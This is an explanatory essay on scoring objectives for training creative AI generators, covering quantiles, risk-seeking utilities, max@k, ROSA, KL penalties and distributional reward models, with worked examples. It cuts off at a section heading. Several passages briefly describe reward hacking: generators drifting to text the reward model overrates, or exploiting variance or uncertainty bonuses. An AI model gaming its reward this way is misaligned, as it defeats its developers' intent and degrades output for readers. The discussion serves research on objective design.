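# Quantile, Risk-Seeking and Distributional Objectives for Training Creative AI

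## Ways to score a work that divides its readers

Models that write stories or make pictures usually learn in two steps. They first learn to imitate a large collection of human work. Developers then have the model produce its own works, score them, and adjust the model so that works like the high-scoring ones become more probable. In most systems, each work's score is a single number, roughly the average rating that people would give it. An average works well enough when readers agree, but fiction, poetry and pictures often divide people. A story that a third of its readers adore and half of them dislike can have the same average as a story that everyone finds acceptable. Other ways of turning a spread of ratings into a training score, most of them borrowed from statistics, finance and the theory of decisions under risk, can rank these two stories in opposite orders.

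### Training a generator against a reward model

The model being trained is the generator, which technical papers call the policy. A second model, the reward model, scores each output by predicting how people would judge it, because having people rate every draft would cost too much.

Many reward models learn from comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick one, and the reward model learns scores that make those picks probable. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, sets out the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, in which only the difference between two scores matters:

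probability that people prefer the first = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of first − score of second)))

A lead of one point means a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison. Learning from comparisons has two limits for works that divide readers. Comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the scale, so "nine or more out of ten" has no meaning for a reward model trained only on them. They also don't show whether a reader liked the winner a little or a lot, a weakness that Dorka notes too.

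A reward model can instead learn from absolute ratings, such as scores out of ten. Training then usually minimizes the squared error between the predicted and actual ratings. When readers rate the same story differently, the single prediction that minimizes this error is the mean of their ratings, even if no reader gave that rating.

With a reward model in hand, developers train the generator to maximize

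expected score − λ · KL(generator ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved from those of the model that training began with. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same, and λ sets how heavily any difference is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgment. Without it, the generator drifts toward text that the reward model overrates, a failure known as reward hacking. Dorka notes that the result can be gibberish.

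A common method for this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The generator writes several outputs for one prompt (64 in that paper's experiments), the reward model scores each of them, and each score becomes an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes outputs with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule limits the size of each update, and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.04. Older methods trained an additional model, about as large as the generator, to estimate the expected score, but GRPO uses the group's average instead. *MDP-GRPO* (2026) still uses GRPO as its baseline, with a small constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero.

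Only an output's score relative to the others in its group matters here. If every output in a group gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and the generator learns nothing from that prompt, a limitation that *RePO* (2025) describes. The problem is worst when the task is too easy or too hard, or when the outputs have become similar.

*Rewarding Creativity* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to storytelling, with a reward model that writes an analysis of a story's quality before it states a preference. For both stories and mathematics, reinforcement learning can use any rule that turns a work into a number, so the score doesn't have to be an average.

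### Six scores for two stories

Suppose ten readers each rate two stories from 1 to 10. Story A gets five 6s and five 7s. Story B gets three 10s, two 7s and five 3s. The standard deviation of the ratings is 0.5 for A and about 3.1 for B. Each set of ten ratings is a small sample from the story's reader-rating distribution, the spread of ratings that different readers would give it. R denotes the rating of a random reader, and E denotes an average over readers.

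| Score | Formula | Setting | Story A | Story B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | E[R] | none | 6.5 | 5.9 | A |
| Upper quantile | smallest r with P(R ≤ r) ≥ q | q = 0.7 | 7 | 7 | tie |
| | | q = 0.8 | 7 | 10 | B |
| Upper-tail mean | average of the highest share p of ratings | p = 0.9 | 6.56 | 6.22 | A |
| | | p = 0.3 | 7 | 10 | B |
| Variance-adjusted score | mean + c · standard deviation | c = −1 | 6.0 | 2.8 | A |
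| | | c = 0.1 | 6.55 | 6.21 | A |
| | | c = 1 | 7.0 | 9.0 | B |
| Delight probability | P(R ≥ b) | b = 7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |
| | | b = 9 | 0 | 0.3 | B |
| Exponential-utility score | (1/β) · ln E[exp(βR)] | β = −1 | 6.38 | 3.69 | A |
| | | β = 0.1 | 6.51 | 6.38 | A |
| | | β = 1 | 6.62 | 8.83 | B |

An upper quantile is a rating that a stated share of readers do not exceed. With whole-number ratings, several values can fit this definition. For example, at the 70th percentile of story B, any number from 7 up to just under 10 has exactly seven readers at or below it. The convention is to take the smallest such value, so the two stories tie at 7. *Quantile regression 40 years on* (Koenker, 2017) gives the formal statement of this convention. The tie holds for every percentile above the 50th, up to and including the 70th. At the 50th, A leads by 6 to 3, and past the 70th, B leads by 10 to 7.

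Koenker calls quantiles "inherently local". Ratings above or below a quantile can change without affecting it, as long as none crosses it. The 80th percentile of story B stays at 10 if all five unhappy readers drop from 3 to 1, so a generator trained on that percentile is not penalized for making them unhappier. But if one of the three enthusiasts gives 7 instead of 10, the 80th percentile falls to 7 and B loses its whole advantage.

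The upper-tail mean is less abrupt, since it averages everything in the top share:

upper-tail mean = (1/p) · ∫ Q(u) du, with u running from 1 − p to 1

where Q(u) is the quantile at level u. The finance literature mostly uses the mirror image, an average over the worst outcomes, under the name conditional value at risk (CVaR), so papers also call the upper version upper CVaR. B leads on this score whenever p is below 0.8. The difference from the plain quantile can be large: at the median A is ahead by 6 to 3, but the average over the top half of ratings puts B ahead by 8.8 to 7.

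Under the variance-adjusted score, B overtakes A once the multiple c passes about 0.23, which is the gap in means (0.6) divided by the gap in standard deviations (2.58). Some authors use the variance instead of the standard deviation, which lowers the crossing point to about 0.065. Unlike the other scores, this one can rise when low ratings get lower if c is positive, because lower ratings can increase the standard deviation. If B's five unhappy readers lower their ratings from 3 to 1, the mean drops to 4.9 but the standard deviation rises to about 4.0, so the story's score goes up for any c above roughly 1.05. A generator trained hard on such a score could gain by annoying people who already disliked its work. A small c avoids this in the example, but no single positive value is safe for every set of ratings.

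The delight probability, the chance that a random reader's rating reaches a fixed high bar, is the easiest score to explain to a non-specialist, but the result depends almost entirely on where the bar is set. With a bar of 9 or more, B scores 0.3 and A scores 0. The stories tie at 7 or more, and at 6 or more A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.5. The measure needs ratings on a scale where the bar has a fixed meaning, which a reward model trained only on comparisons does not provide.

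The exponential-utility score has one parameter, β. As β approaches zero the score becomes the mean, and as β grows it approaches the highest rating; with β negative and growing in size it approaches the lowest. Economists read it as a certainty equivalent, the sure rating that would be worth as much as the gamble on a random reader. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, give the standard illustration of a taste for certainty: offered either 50 for sure or a 5 percent chance of 1000, which have equal averages, most people take the 50. That preference is risk-averse. A risk-seeking chooser takes the gamble. Their survey also shows how the exponential score relates to the variance. For small β it is approximately

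mean + (β/2) · variance

which predicts that B should overtake A near β = 0.13. The exact crossing is at about 0.128.

The effect of β is easier to see as reweighting, since the score weights each rating by exp(βR) before averaging. In story B, the three enthusiasts are 30 percent of the readers, but they carry about 47 percent of the weight at β = 0.13. At β = 1 they carry about 97 percent, so the other seven readers hardly affect the score. A β of 0.13 on marks out of ten is equivalent to 1.3 on marks from 0 to 1, because the effect depends on the rating scale. Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026) warn in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* that there is no consensus on the sign of β. In their notation, a positive β is risk-averse, the reverse of the table above.

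The choice of score changes what the generator learns. If the two stories form a GRPO group of two and are scored by their means, A gets an advantage of +1 and B gets −1, so the generator learns to write more like A. Scoring them by their 80th percentiles swaps the signs, and it learns to write more like B. Scoring them by their 70th percentiles makes both advantages zero, and it learns nothing from the pair. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, A's lead of 0.6 in the means and B's lead of 3 in the 80th percentiles produce updates of the same size.

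Ten readers are too few to judge a story like B reliably. The standard error of its mean is about 1 point, which is larger than the 0.6-point gap between the two stories, while the standard error for A is under 0.2. Estimating B's mean as precisely as A's would take about 38 times as many readers. Divisive works need more readers whichever score is used.

All of these formulas are older than language models. Markowitz proposed weighing the mean against the variance in 1952, for financial portfolios. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Howard and Matheson, 1972) applied exponential utility to sequential decision problems, and "risk-sensitive" has often meant the exponential criterion ever since. *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) introduced quantile regression, which estimates how a quantile varies with the features of a case. Koenker traces the lopsided error measure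 behind it to Edgeworth in 1888. Distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts the whole spread of future reward instead of its average, had forerunners in the 1980s but took off with Bellemare et al. (2017) and a quantile version by Dabney et al. (2018).

### Spread among readers, among outputs and in the reward model

Every formula in the table turns a list of numbers into one number. The arithmetic is the same wherever the list comes from, and papers on "risk-seeking" or "uncertainty-aware" training apply these formulas to three different kinds of list.

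The two stories illustrate reader disagreement, the spread in readers' ratings of one work that remains however much data anyone collects. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known collection of preferences about chat answers in which annotators agreed with one another only about 63 percent of the time. Distributional reward models are designed to capture this disagreement by predicting a spread of ratings for each work. Dorka's model predicts a set of quantiles, while the model of Wang and colleagues produces sample ratings from which one can compute a mean, a variance or a quantile. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats a user's satisfaction with a given response as a random quantity and chooses among finished candidates by the risk-averse exponential score, with no retraining. It also computes the risk premium, which is the gap between the mean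 and that score. At a risk-aversion strength of 1, the premium is 0.12 for story A and 2.21 for story B, so a rule that caps the premium at 1 would reject B without considering its merits.

Their definition also includes some noise. The same reader may give a story 6 on Monday and 8 on Friday, and one rating per reader isn't enough to separate mood from taste.

The output-score distribution is a different list: one generator, one prompt, many works, one score for each. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, apply the exponential-utility score here, to the spread of results across a model's attempts at a mathematics problem. The related measure max@k is the expected score of the best of k outputs; with right-or-wrong scores its name is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Both are set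 objectives, meaning that they score several outputs together. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, show how close max@k is to the quantile scores. It equals

∫ Q(u^(1/k)) du, with u running from 0 to 1

where Q is now the quantile function of the output scores. With k = 1 this is the ordinary mean, and a larger k shifts the weight toward the high quantiles.

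What a high percentile means depends on what the scores in the list belong to. If story B's ten numbers were instead the scores of ten *different* stories that one generator wrote for one prompt, a high 80th percentile would mean that the generator writes something superb about three times in ten, and readers might agree completely about which three. That is useful if somebody will pick the best draft, but it doesn't show whether any single story divides its readers.

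The reverse confusion does more damage. Suppose a reward model gives only mean ratings, 6.5 for A and 5.9 for B, and a developer who hopes for bolder fiction trains the generator with a risk-seeking exponential objective over outputs. The objective gives more weight to outputs with higher scores, so A gets more weight than B at every value of β, and making the objective more risk-seeking only widens the gap. Averaging the ratings removed the information that three readers admired B, and no later change to the output scores can recover it. To favor divisive work as such, an objective has to act on the distribution of reader ratings.

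The spread of output scores is also different from output diversity, which is how much the works themselves differ. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), a paper on creative generation, defines diversity as the expected dissimilarity between two independent responses to the same prompt, and defines quality separately, as the expected usefulness of a response. Ten versions of one plot have little diversity, but their scores will vary widely if some are told well and others badly. It is also possible for ten very different stories to all score a 7.

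Model uncertainty, the last of the three, comes from gaps in what the reward model has learned. Researchers usually measure it by training an ensemble of reward models that differ in their random starting points or their data, then taking the standard deviation of their predictions for one work. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods of this sort and uses them to build a range of plausible scores, the average prediction plus or minus a multiple of the ensemble's standard deviation. If five reward models all predict a mean of 5.9 for story B, model uncertainty is zero even though readers are sharply divided. If the five predict 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 for a story in an unfamiliar form, the standard deviation is about 1.6, and it would be the same even if every human reader gave that story a 7.

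Textbooks define model uncertainty as the part of uncertainty that more data would remove. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition does not match how researchers measure it. In one case Young constructs, the standard measure classifies all the uncertainty as ignorance, yet no amount of training data of the same kind reduces it. A plausible counterpart in fiction is a dataset of anonymous ratings, since a million more of them would still not show which readers like which stories. Young also shows that disagreement among the models in an ensemble partly reflects how they were trained. It can fall to zero while real uncertainty remains, so low disagreement is weak evidence that a reward model can judge a strange new poem.

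Statisticians call spread from inherent variation aleatoric and spread from ignorance epistemic, but papers apply these terms to different things. Dorka uses "aleatoric" for differences among readers. So does *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024), which predicts a distribution of scores to represent those differences and uses an ensemble to estimate the model's ignorance. GX-Chen and colleagues use "aleatoric" for variation among a generator's outputs. Their "epistemic" part is a distribution over whole reward functions, which covers both ambiguity in what a user wants and errors in the reward model.

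Zou and colleagues deliberately use one of the spreads as a proxy for another. Ratings from many people are seldom available for a new response, so they make small changes to the reward model, measure how much its score varies, and use that instability in place of human disagreement. They do not assume that the guarantees they prove for real ratings also hold for the proxy, and they test it against held-out human judgments of chat responses. The proxy could easily fail for stories, since an unusual style might make a reward model's score unstable without dividing readers.

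Mixing the two kinds of spread is fairly harmless for a risk-averse developer, who counts both against a work. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) computes them separately, one from an ensemble and one from repeated human annotations, and treats each as a warning that the reward may be wrong. Under that rule, story B loses points because its readers differ. A developer who wants to encourage divisive work needs to reward spread among readers and penalize, or at least not reward, spread that comes from the reward model's own uncertainty. If a training score adds a bonus for "uncertainty" without separating the two, the easiest way for the generator to earn it is a form of reward hacking, in which it produces text that the reward model cannot judge.

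## Mathematical results: which objectives call for varied output

Training on 80th percentiles instead of means favors story B over story A. The mathematics gives no reason to expect that training on an upper quantile also widens the range of stories the generator writes for a prompt.

### One score per work

Fix a prompt, and let s(y) be the training score of a work y under any of the six formulas. If the generator writes y with probability π(y), its expected score is

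Σ π(y) · s(y), summed over all possible works

A generator's value is the average of its stories' scores, weighted by how often it writes each story. That average can't exceed the highest single score, and a generator reaches this limit by writing the top-scoring story every time. If A and B are the only possible stories, the best generator under training on mean ratings always writes A, for a value of 6.5. Under training on 80th percentiles, the best generator always writes B, for a value of 10, and giving A a share p of the output lowers that to 10 − 3p. The argument holds however the score s is calculated. Using an upper quantile changes which story scores highest, but the best generator still repeats one story.

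The exception is when several outputs tie for the top score. Infinitely many generators are then optimal, as Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. A generator that always repeats one top-scoring output has the same value as one that produces all of them in turn. Ties could be common with quantiles, because the 80th percentile of whole-number ratings out of ten has only ten possible values.

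Training tends to break such ties in favor of whatever the generator already writes most. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze an idealized learner with one adjustable number for each possible output. The odds between outputs i and j change at the rate

d/dt ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an output's probability and a is its advantage, the score minus the current average. Suppose two stories tie at 8, everything else scores 5, and the generator writes the first story 20 percent of the time and the second 10 percent. Both have an advantage of 2.1, but the first gets twice the push because it appears twice as often. Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable and describe the divergence as exponential. For exact ties that overstates the speed, since the advantages shrink toward zero as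 the inferior stories disappear.

Their remedy divides each output's score by how often the generator currently produces it. At the optimum, outputs appear in proportion to their scores. This suits tasks with a short list of possible answers better than it suits fiction. The method estimates frequency by counting repeats within a training group, but two stories are almost never identical. Every count would be one and the correction would cancel out, unless somebody first sorted the stories into kinds. The proportional rule would also produce weak stories too often, since a story that scores 3 would appear almost half as often as one that scores 6.5.

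Predicting each reader's rating separately doesn't remove the problem if a formula then merges the ratings into one score per work. GX-Chen and colleagues give a short proof in their paper on reward uncertainty, which also supplied the quantile form of max@k. If each reader loves a single, different work and gives zero to everything else, a formula that treats readers alike must give all the favorites the same score. The expected score then depends only on how often the generator writes any reader's favorite, so always writing the same favorite scores as well as varying the output to serve every reader.

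### The penalty for leaving the starting model

The KL penalty does spread the optimum. With a penalty of weight λ, the best generator has the form

π*(y) proportional to π₀(y) · exp(s(y) / λ)

where π₀ is the starting model. Suppose the starting model writes A and B equally often and λ is 1. Training on mean ratings, where A leads by 0.6, gives a mix of about 65 percent A and 35 percent B. Training on 80th percentiles, where B leads by 3, gives about 95 percent B. Here the upper quantile makes the output *less* varied than the mean does, because it puts the two stories further apart. For other pairs it could do the opposite. The spread comes from the starting model and from the size of the score gaps relative to λ.

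*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues from this formula that common settings specify a repetitive target, so a generator that loses variety may be doing exactly what its objective requires. The paper identifies two causes. First, the odds depend exponentially on differences in score, so cutting λ from 1 to 0.1 turns the 0.6-point gap in means into odds of about 400 to 1. Second, works with equal scores keep the odds they had in the starting model. If that model writes quest stories 100 times as often as equally good stories told in letters, the optimum does too, at every value of λ.

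Dymetman shows that, for right-or-wrong scores, the optimum approaches the starting model with its wrong outputs removed as λ approaches zero. In his example, the starting model assigns probabilities of 10, 22 and 18 percent to three correct outputs and 25 percent to each of two wrong ones. In the limit, the correct outputs get 20, 44 and 36 percent, which preserves their original proportions. A real generator usually can't match this target exactly, and a small λ can then favor repetitive output. Dymetman compares a candidate that is 93 percent correct and close to the ideal proportions with one that is 98 percent correct but puts 88 percent of its output on a single answer. For small enough λ, the objective ranks the second higher.

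A per-work score can produce an even spread if it compensates for the starting model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues do this by raising the scores of good outputs that the starting model rarely produces. By the formula above, a story that starts out 100 times rarer than an equally good one needs λ · ln 100 extra points, or about 4.6λ, to become equally probable. These points depend on rarity under the starting model, and they would have the same effect whether the original score was a mean or a quantile.

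### The best of several works under one fixed score

Since max@k scores k outputs together, it might seem to require that they differ. With one fixed score per work, it doesn't. The best of k outputs can't score higher than the best possible work, and a generator that always writes that work reaches the limit. Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying*, derive an exact formula for any list of outputs. For stories A and B with fixed scores of 6.5 and 5.9, and a share p of the output going to A, it reduces to

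max@k = 6.5 − 0.6 · (1 − p)^k

The maximum is at p = 1 for every k, but a larger k reduces the penalty for variety. An even mix of A and B loses 0.3 points when k is 1 and less than 0.04 when k is 4. Training with a larger k may therefore keep some variety for longer.

Maximizing an upper quantile of a generator's output scores constrains the output even less. The 80th percentile, for example, reaches its maximum once the best work makes up more than 20 percent of the output. The rest could be varied, repetitive or terrible without changing the value.

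Adding the KL penalty again brings back the starting model's spread. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, solve for the optimum of pass@k with this penalty. It is the same reweighted starting model as in ordinary training, except that the penalty's weight becomes

λ / (k · (1 − p*)^(k−1))

where p* is the optimal generator's chance of success on that prompt. With k = 4, the penalty is 250 times as strong as usual on a prompt where the optimal generator succeeds 90 percent of the time, and about a third as strong where it succeeds 10 percent of the time. The generator therefore stays closer to its starting model on easy prompts, which preserves whatever variety was there. For graded scores, max@k is equivalent to ordinary training on a transformed score. Works with equal scores still have equal transformed scores, so they keep their starting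 odds here as well.

### Drawing a reader at random

GX-Chen and colleagues add a second ingredient, a reward function drawn at random. They call the method Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA). In a creative setting each reward function can represent one reader, or an audience of readers with the same taste. The procedure draws a reader, has the generator write n works independently, keeps the score of the work that this reader likes best, and averages over many draws:

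ROSA value = E over readers [ E over n works [ max(R(y₁), …, R(yₙ)) ] ]

Here R(y) is the rating that the drawn reader gives to work y. If a developer instead averages the readers' ratings before taking the best of n, the objective becomes max@k with one fixed score, and its optimum is repetitive again. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (Onoda, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about images, with visual categories in place of readers.

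The main theorem covers m equally large audiences. Each gives a rating of 1 to its own favorite work and 0 to everything else, and no two audiences share a favorite. For any n of at least 2, the only optimal generator writes each favorite with probability 1/m. To see why, let pᵢ be the share of output that goes to the favorite of audience i. The chance that at least one of n works pleases that audience is

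1 − (1 − pᵢ)^n

Increasing pᵢ, the share of output for audience i, raises this chance at the rate n(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), which falls as pᵢ grows. Moving output from a well-served audience to a poorly served one therefore raises the total until all the shares are equal. With n = 1 the rate is constant, so an even mix scores the same as any other mix of favorites.

GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the even mix remains optimal if the maximum is replaced by any rule for combining a reader's n ratings that rises with each additional favorite, but by less each time. Variety helps because a second copy of a favorite is worth less to the same reader than the first.

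They also suggest keeping n, the number of works, between 2 and 2m, where m is the number of audiences. For equal audiences, the objective is most sharply peaked around the even mix when n is about 2m. If n is much larger, the works drawn from almost any mix will include everyone's favorite, so the objective becomes flat and training slows.

The same objective had appeared earlier under the name ReMax, which Nishimori and colleagues developed from a 2022 preprint to make game-playing agents explore. In one of their examples, a safe option always gives a reward of 2, while a risky one usually gives nothing but occasionally gives a large reward, for an average of 1. If the options are stories, every reader rates the safe one 2. At the example's most extreme setting, one reader in ten rates the risky story 10 and the rest rate it 0. A model trained to maximize the mean rating never writes the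 risky story. With two works per reader, a model that is optimal under ReMax writes it about 31 percent of the time.

In ReMax, the randomness represents an agent's uncertainty about which option has the highest reward. As the agent learns, this uncertainty shrinks and the optimum returns to a single choice. ROSA can also use a distribution of this kind, drawn from an ensemble of reward models. The variety then hedges against uncertainty in the reward model and should shrink as that model improves, while variety that comes from reader disagreement would remain.

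### Three audiences of unequal size

When audiences differ in size, the optimum depends on n. Let αᵢ be the share of readers in audience i. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimal generator serves the g largest audiences, with output shares

pᵢ = 1 − (g − 1) · αᵢ^(−1/(n−1)) / Σⱼ αⱼ^(−1/(n−1))

where j runs over the audiences served, and g is the largest number for which every share is positive. Take audiences of 60, 30 and 10 percent, each with its own favorite story. For n = 2 the exponent is −1, so the three terms are 1.67, 3.33 and 10. Trying g = 3 gives the smallest audience a share of 1 − 2 · 10/15, which is negative, so the formula drops it. With g = 2 the shares are 1 − 1.67/5 and 1 − 3.33/5, or two-thirds and one-third.

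| Works per reader in training (n) | Output for the 60% audience | Output for the 30% audience | Output for the 10% audience | Readers who find their favorite among n works | Readers who get their favorite if shown one work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 0% | 70% | 50% |
| 3 | 59% | 41% | 0% | 80% | 48% |
| 4 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 86% | 43% |
| 10 | 39% | 35% | 26% | 99% | 37% |

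The smallest audience gets no output at n = 2 because output for the two larger audiences raises the objective more. At the two-thirds and one-third split, one more percentage point of output for either larger audience raises the objective by 0.4 points. The first percentage point for the smallest audience would raise it by only 0.2, since that audience is a tenth of readers and each reader sees only two works. At n = 3 the smallest audience still gets no output, though the margin is small. At n = 4 it gets some, because readers in the larger audiences are already so likely to find their favorite that more output for them adds little. If the two larger audiences keep their two-to-one ratio, the third needs more than about 18 percent of all readers to get any output at n = 2.

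The choice of n therefore determines which audiences the generator writes for, even if no reader will ever see n works. When each reader receives a single story (last column of the table), always writing the majority's favorite pleases 60 percent of readers, while the generator trained with n = 4 pleases 43 percent. GX-Chen and colleagues describe their method as inducing diversity "without sacrificing expected reward". That is true when the audiences are equal in size, since every mix of favorites then pleases the same share of readers. It is also true when the reward counts any audience's favorite as a success. It isn't true for these three audiences if a randomly chosen reader gets one story. The objective is better suited to applications that offer several drafts to choose from than to those that offer a single draft.

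The formula also does not give proportional representation. At n = 4, audiences of 60, 30 and 10 percent get shares of 51, 38 and 11 percent, and the shares approach equal thirds as n grows. A developer who wanted shares of exactly 60, 30 and 10 percent could average each audience's satisfaction over all outputs, take the logarithms of those averages, and maximize their sum weighted by audience size. Objectives of this kind, which apply a curved function after averaging, can also have varied optima. GX-Chen and colleagues' objection to them is practical, because a straightforward estimate of the training signal from samples is biased.

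### Entropy and diversity bonuses

Most earlier methods keep one score per work and add a reward for variety. An entropy bonus rewards the generator for spreading its probability over many outputs. At the optimum, each work's probability is proportional to exp(score/τ), where τ is the weight of the bonus, so every possible text gets some probability, including the worst. With τ = 0.2, a text that scores 0 is about 150 times less probable than one that scores 1, but if there were a million texts scoring 0 for every one scoring 1, nearly all the output would still be bad. The KL penalty avoids this to the extent that the starting model already gives bad texts very little probability.

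A diversity bonus measures how much the outputs differ from one another, so it needs a definition of difference. It can be added to the score or multiplied by it. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that both entropy and diversity bonuses can rank a worse generator above a better one. In their example, two good works, X and Y, score 1, and a bad work, Z, scores 0. One kind of bonus multiplies each work's score by its average difference from the other works in the sample. A generator that writes X almost every time produces nearly all good work but gets a value near zero because its outputs hardly differ. A generator that picks X or Z at random with equal probability gets 0.25, even though half its output is bad.

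The set objective in *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the average score of several outputs by the diversity of the set. If diversity is the share of distinct works in a sample of four, the optimal generator in the test case writes Z about 7 percent of the time. Adding a bad work that differs from the rest can raise the diversity factor by more than it lowers the average.

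Orney and colleagues intend something close to this. In their work on mathematical reasoning, they want an unsuccessful but novel attempt to earn credit, so that the model keeps refining a promising method that has not worked yet. This defense and the criticism can both be right, because the defense is about how the model learns and the criticism is about the generator that training aims for. A failed experiment in narrative form might be worth encouraging early in training, but it would be hard to justify an objective whose ideal generator still produces such failures.

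They also criticize added bonuses because an output can earn credit for being good or for being different without being both, and because the bonuses need careful tuning. The test case supports the second criticism. If the bonus is the chance that two outputs differ, any positive weight up to 1 gives the ideal result, an even mix of X and Y, but at a weight of 2, a sixth of the output is Z. A small added bonus does as well as ROSA in a case this simple, but developers seldom know the safe range of weights in advance.

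GX-Chen and colleagues state that ROSA ranks imperfect generators correctly, but this claim is too broad. Let X and Y be the favorites of two equal audiences, let Z be a work that nobody likes, and let n = 4. A generator that always writes X has a ROSA value of 0.5. One that writes X and Y 40 percent of the time each, and Z the remaining 20 percent, has a value of 0.87. So ROSA too can rank a generator with some worthless output above one with none, because serving the second audience raises the value by more than the worthless output lowers it. ROSA does have a more limited advantage, which is that replacing a work nobody likes with some reader's favorite never lowers the value, whereas under the multiplied bonuses it can.

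### Known audiences and overlapping tastes

The formula for audience shares assumes that every reader has exactly one favorite, is indifferent to everything else, and belongs to an audience whose size is known. The objective itself can be computed without the first two conditions, but computing it requires knowing which ratings come from the same reader or audience, so predicting each work's rating distribution separately isn't enough. Suppose two stories each delight 30 percent of readers. Their upper quantiles and delight probabilities are the same whether one group loves both stories or two separate groups love one each. With n = 2, an even mix of the two stories has a ROSA value of 0.30 in the first case and 0.45 in the second, so variety helps only in the second case.

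The theorem also assumes that each audience has a single favorite work, so with three audiences the ideal generator writes only three stories. In practice, an audience might love hundreds of ghost stories equally. The formula would then set the share of ghost stories in the output but wouldn't require them to differ from one another. Within each audience, the problem of ties returns, and the generator again drifts toward whichever story it already produces most often.

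Partly shared tastes change the answer more sharply. Suppose two equal audiences each have a favorite story, which they rate 1 and the other audience rates 0, and everyone rates a third, compromise story c. With n = 2, the optimal generator never writes the compromise if c is 0.5 or less. Above that, it gives the compromise a share of 2c − 1 and splits the rest between the favorites. The compromise takes 60 percent of the output at c = 0.8 and all of it at c = 1. Real readers of fiction agree about a lot, so the best output under a ROSA objective built from their ratings could be much less varied than the theorem suggests.

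*Vector Policy Optimization* (Bahlous-Boldi, Puri et al., 2026) analyzes one form of overlap. In its model, everyone judges works by the same criteria but weights the criteria differently. The objective is the best score in a set, averaged over random weightings. The paper proves that the best set of a given size contains no duplicates as long as enough distinct works each score highest under some range of weightings. The set never needs a work that doesn't score highest under any weighting.

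Suppose three stories score (10, 2), (2, 10) and (7, 7) for prose and plot. The balanced story has the highest weighted score when the weight on prose is between 0.375 and 0.625, so a best set of three includes it. If it scored (5.5, 5.5), it would never have the highest weighted score, even though neither of the others beats it on both criteria, and including it would not raise the objective. The theorem concerns a set that the generator writes as a single sequence, in which each new story can take account of the earlier ones. It doesn't determine how often a generator that writes each story independently should produce each kind.

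## Reward models that predict a spread of ratings

To train on an 80th percentile or a delight probability, a developer needs a reward model that can predict that value for stories nobody has rated. Distributional reward models share most of their structure with ordinary reward models. A language model, called the backbone, turns the prompt and the work into a long list of numbers, called features. A small final component, called the head, turns the features into a prediction. The designs differ mainly in what the head outputs and what labels it is trained on.

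### Learning a spread from comparisons

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) starts from a flaw in ordinary comparison training. It proves that when readers differ, Bradley–Terry scores rank works by Borda count (a work's average chance of winning a comparison with the others) rather than by average rating.

One of its examples, adapted here to stories, shows how this affects divisive work. Story 1 gets a 10 from 60 percent of readers and a 0 from the rest. Story 2 gets a 3 from 90 percent and a 1 from the rest, and story 3 gets a 2 from everyone. Story 1 has the highest mean (6, against 2.8 and 2), and most readers prefer it to either rival. But it wins only 60 percent of its comparisons, while story 2 wins 65 percent because 90 percent of readers prefer it to story 3. An ordinary reward model therefore ranks the bland story 2 first. Learning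 from comparisons can rank divisive works lower than averaging their ratings would.

Siththaranjan and colleagues replace the single score with a distribution, in two versions. The mean-and-variance head outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each work and treats ratings as normally distributed:

probability that a beats b = Φ( (μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²) )

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The categorical head instead assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced values. The chance that a beats b is the total probability of the pairs in which a's value is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. Training adjusts both heads to maximize the probability of the observed choices.

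The paper also measures r², the share of total variance in scores that comes from differences between works rather than from the spread within each work. With the mean-and-variance head, r² was 0.89 on chat comparisons labeled for helpfulness alone and 0.77 on those labeled for harmlessness alone. It fell to 0.53 on a mixture of the two that didn't show which standard applied to which pair. With the categorical head, r² also fell, from 0.63 and 0.53 to 0.41. Because the two heads give different values on the same data, r² is useful for comparing datasets under one head, but not as an absolute measure of disagreement.

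Both heads have a weakness that matters for fiction. Their formulas draw the two ratings independently, as if different readers had judged the two stories, but in a real comparison the same person judges both. Suppose half of readers love ghost stories and rate two of them 9 and 8, while the other half rate the same two 3 and 2. Everyone prefers the first story, but independent draws from the correct distributions would make it win only 75 percent of the time. To match the data, the head has to shrink the spreads or widen the gap between the average ratings, so it will tend to understate disagreement about works that appeal to the same audience.

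### Learning quantiles from ratings

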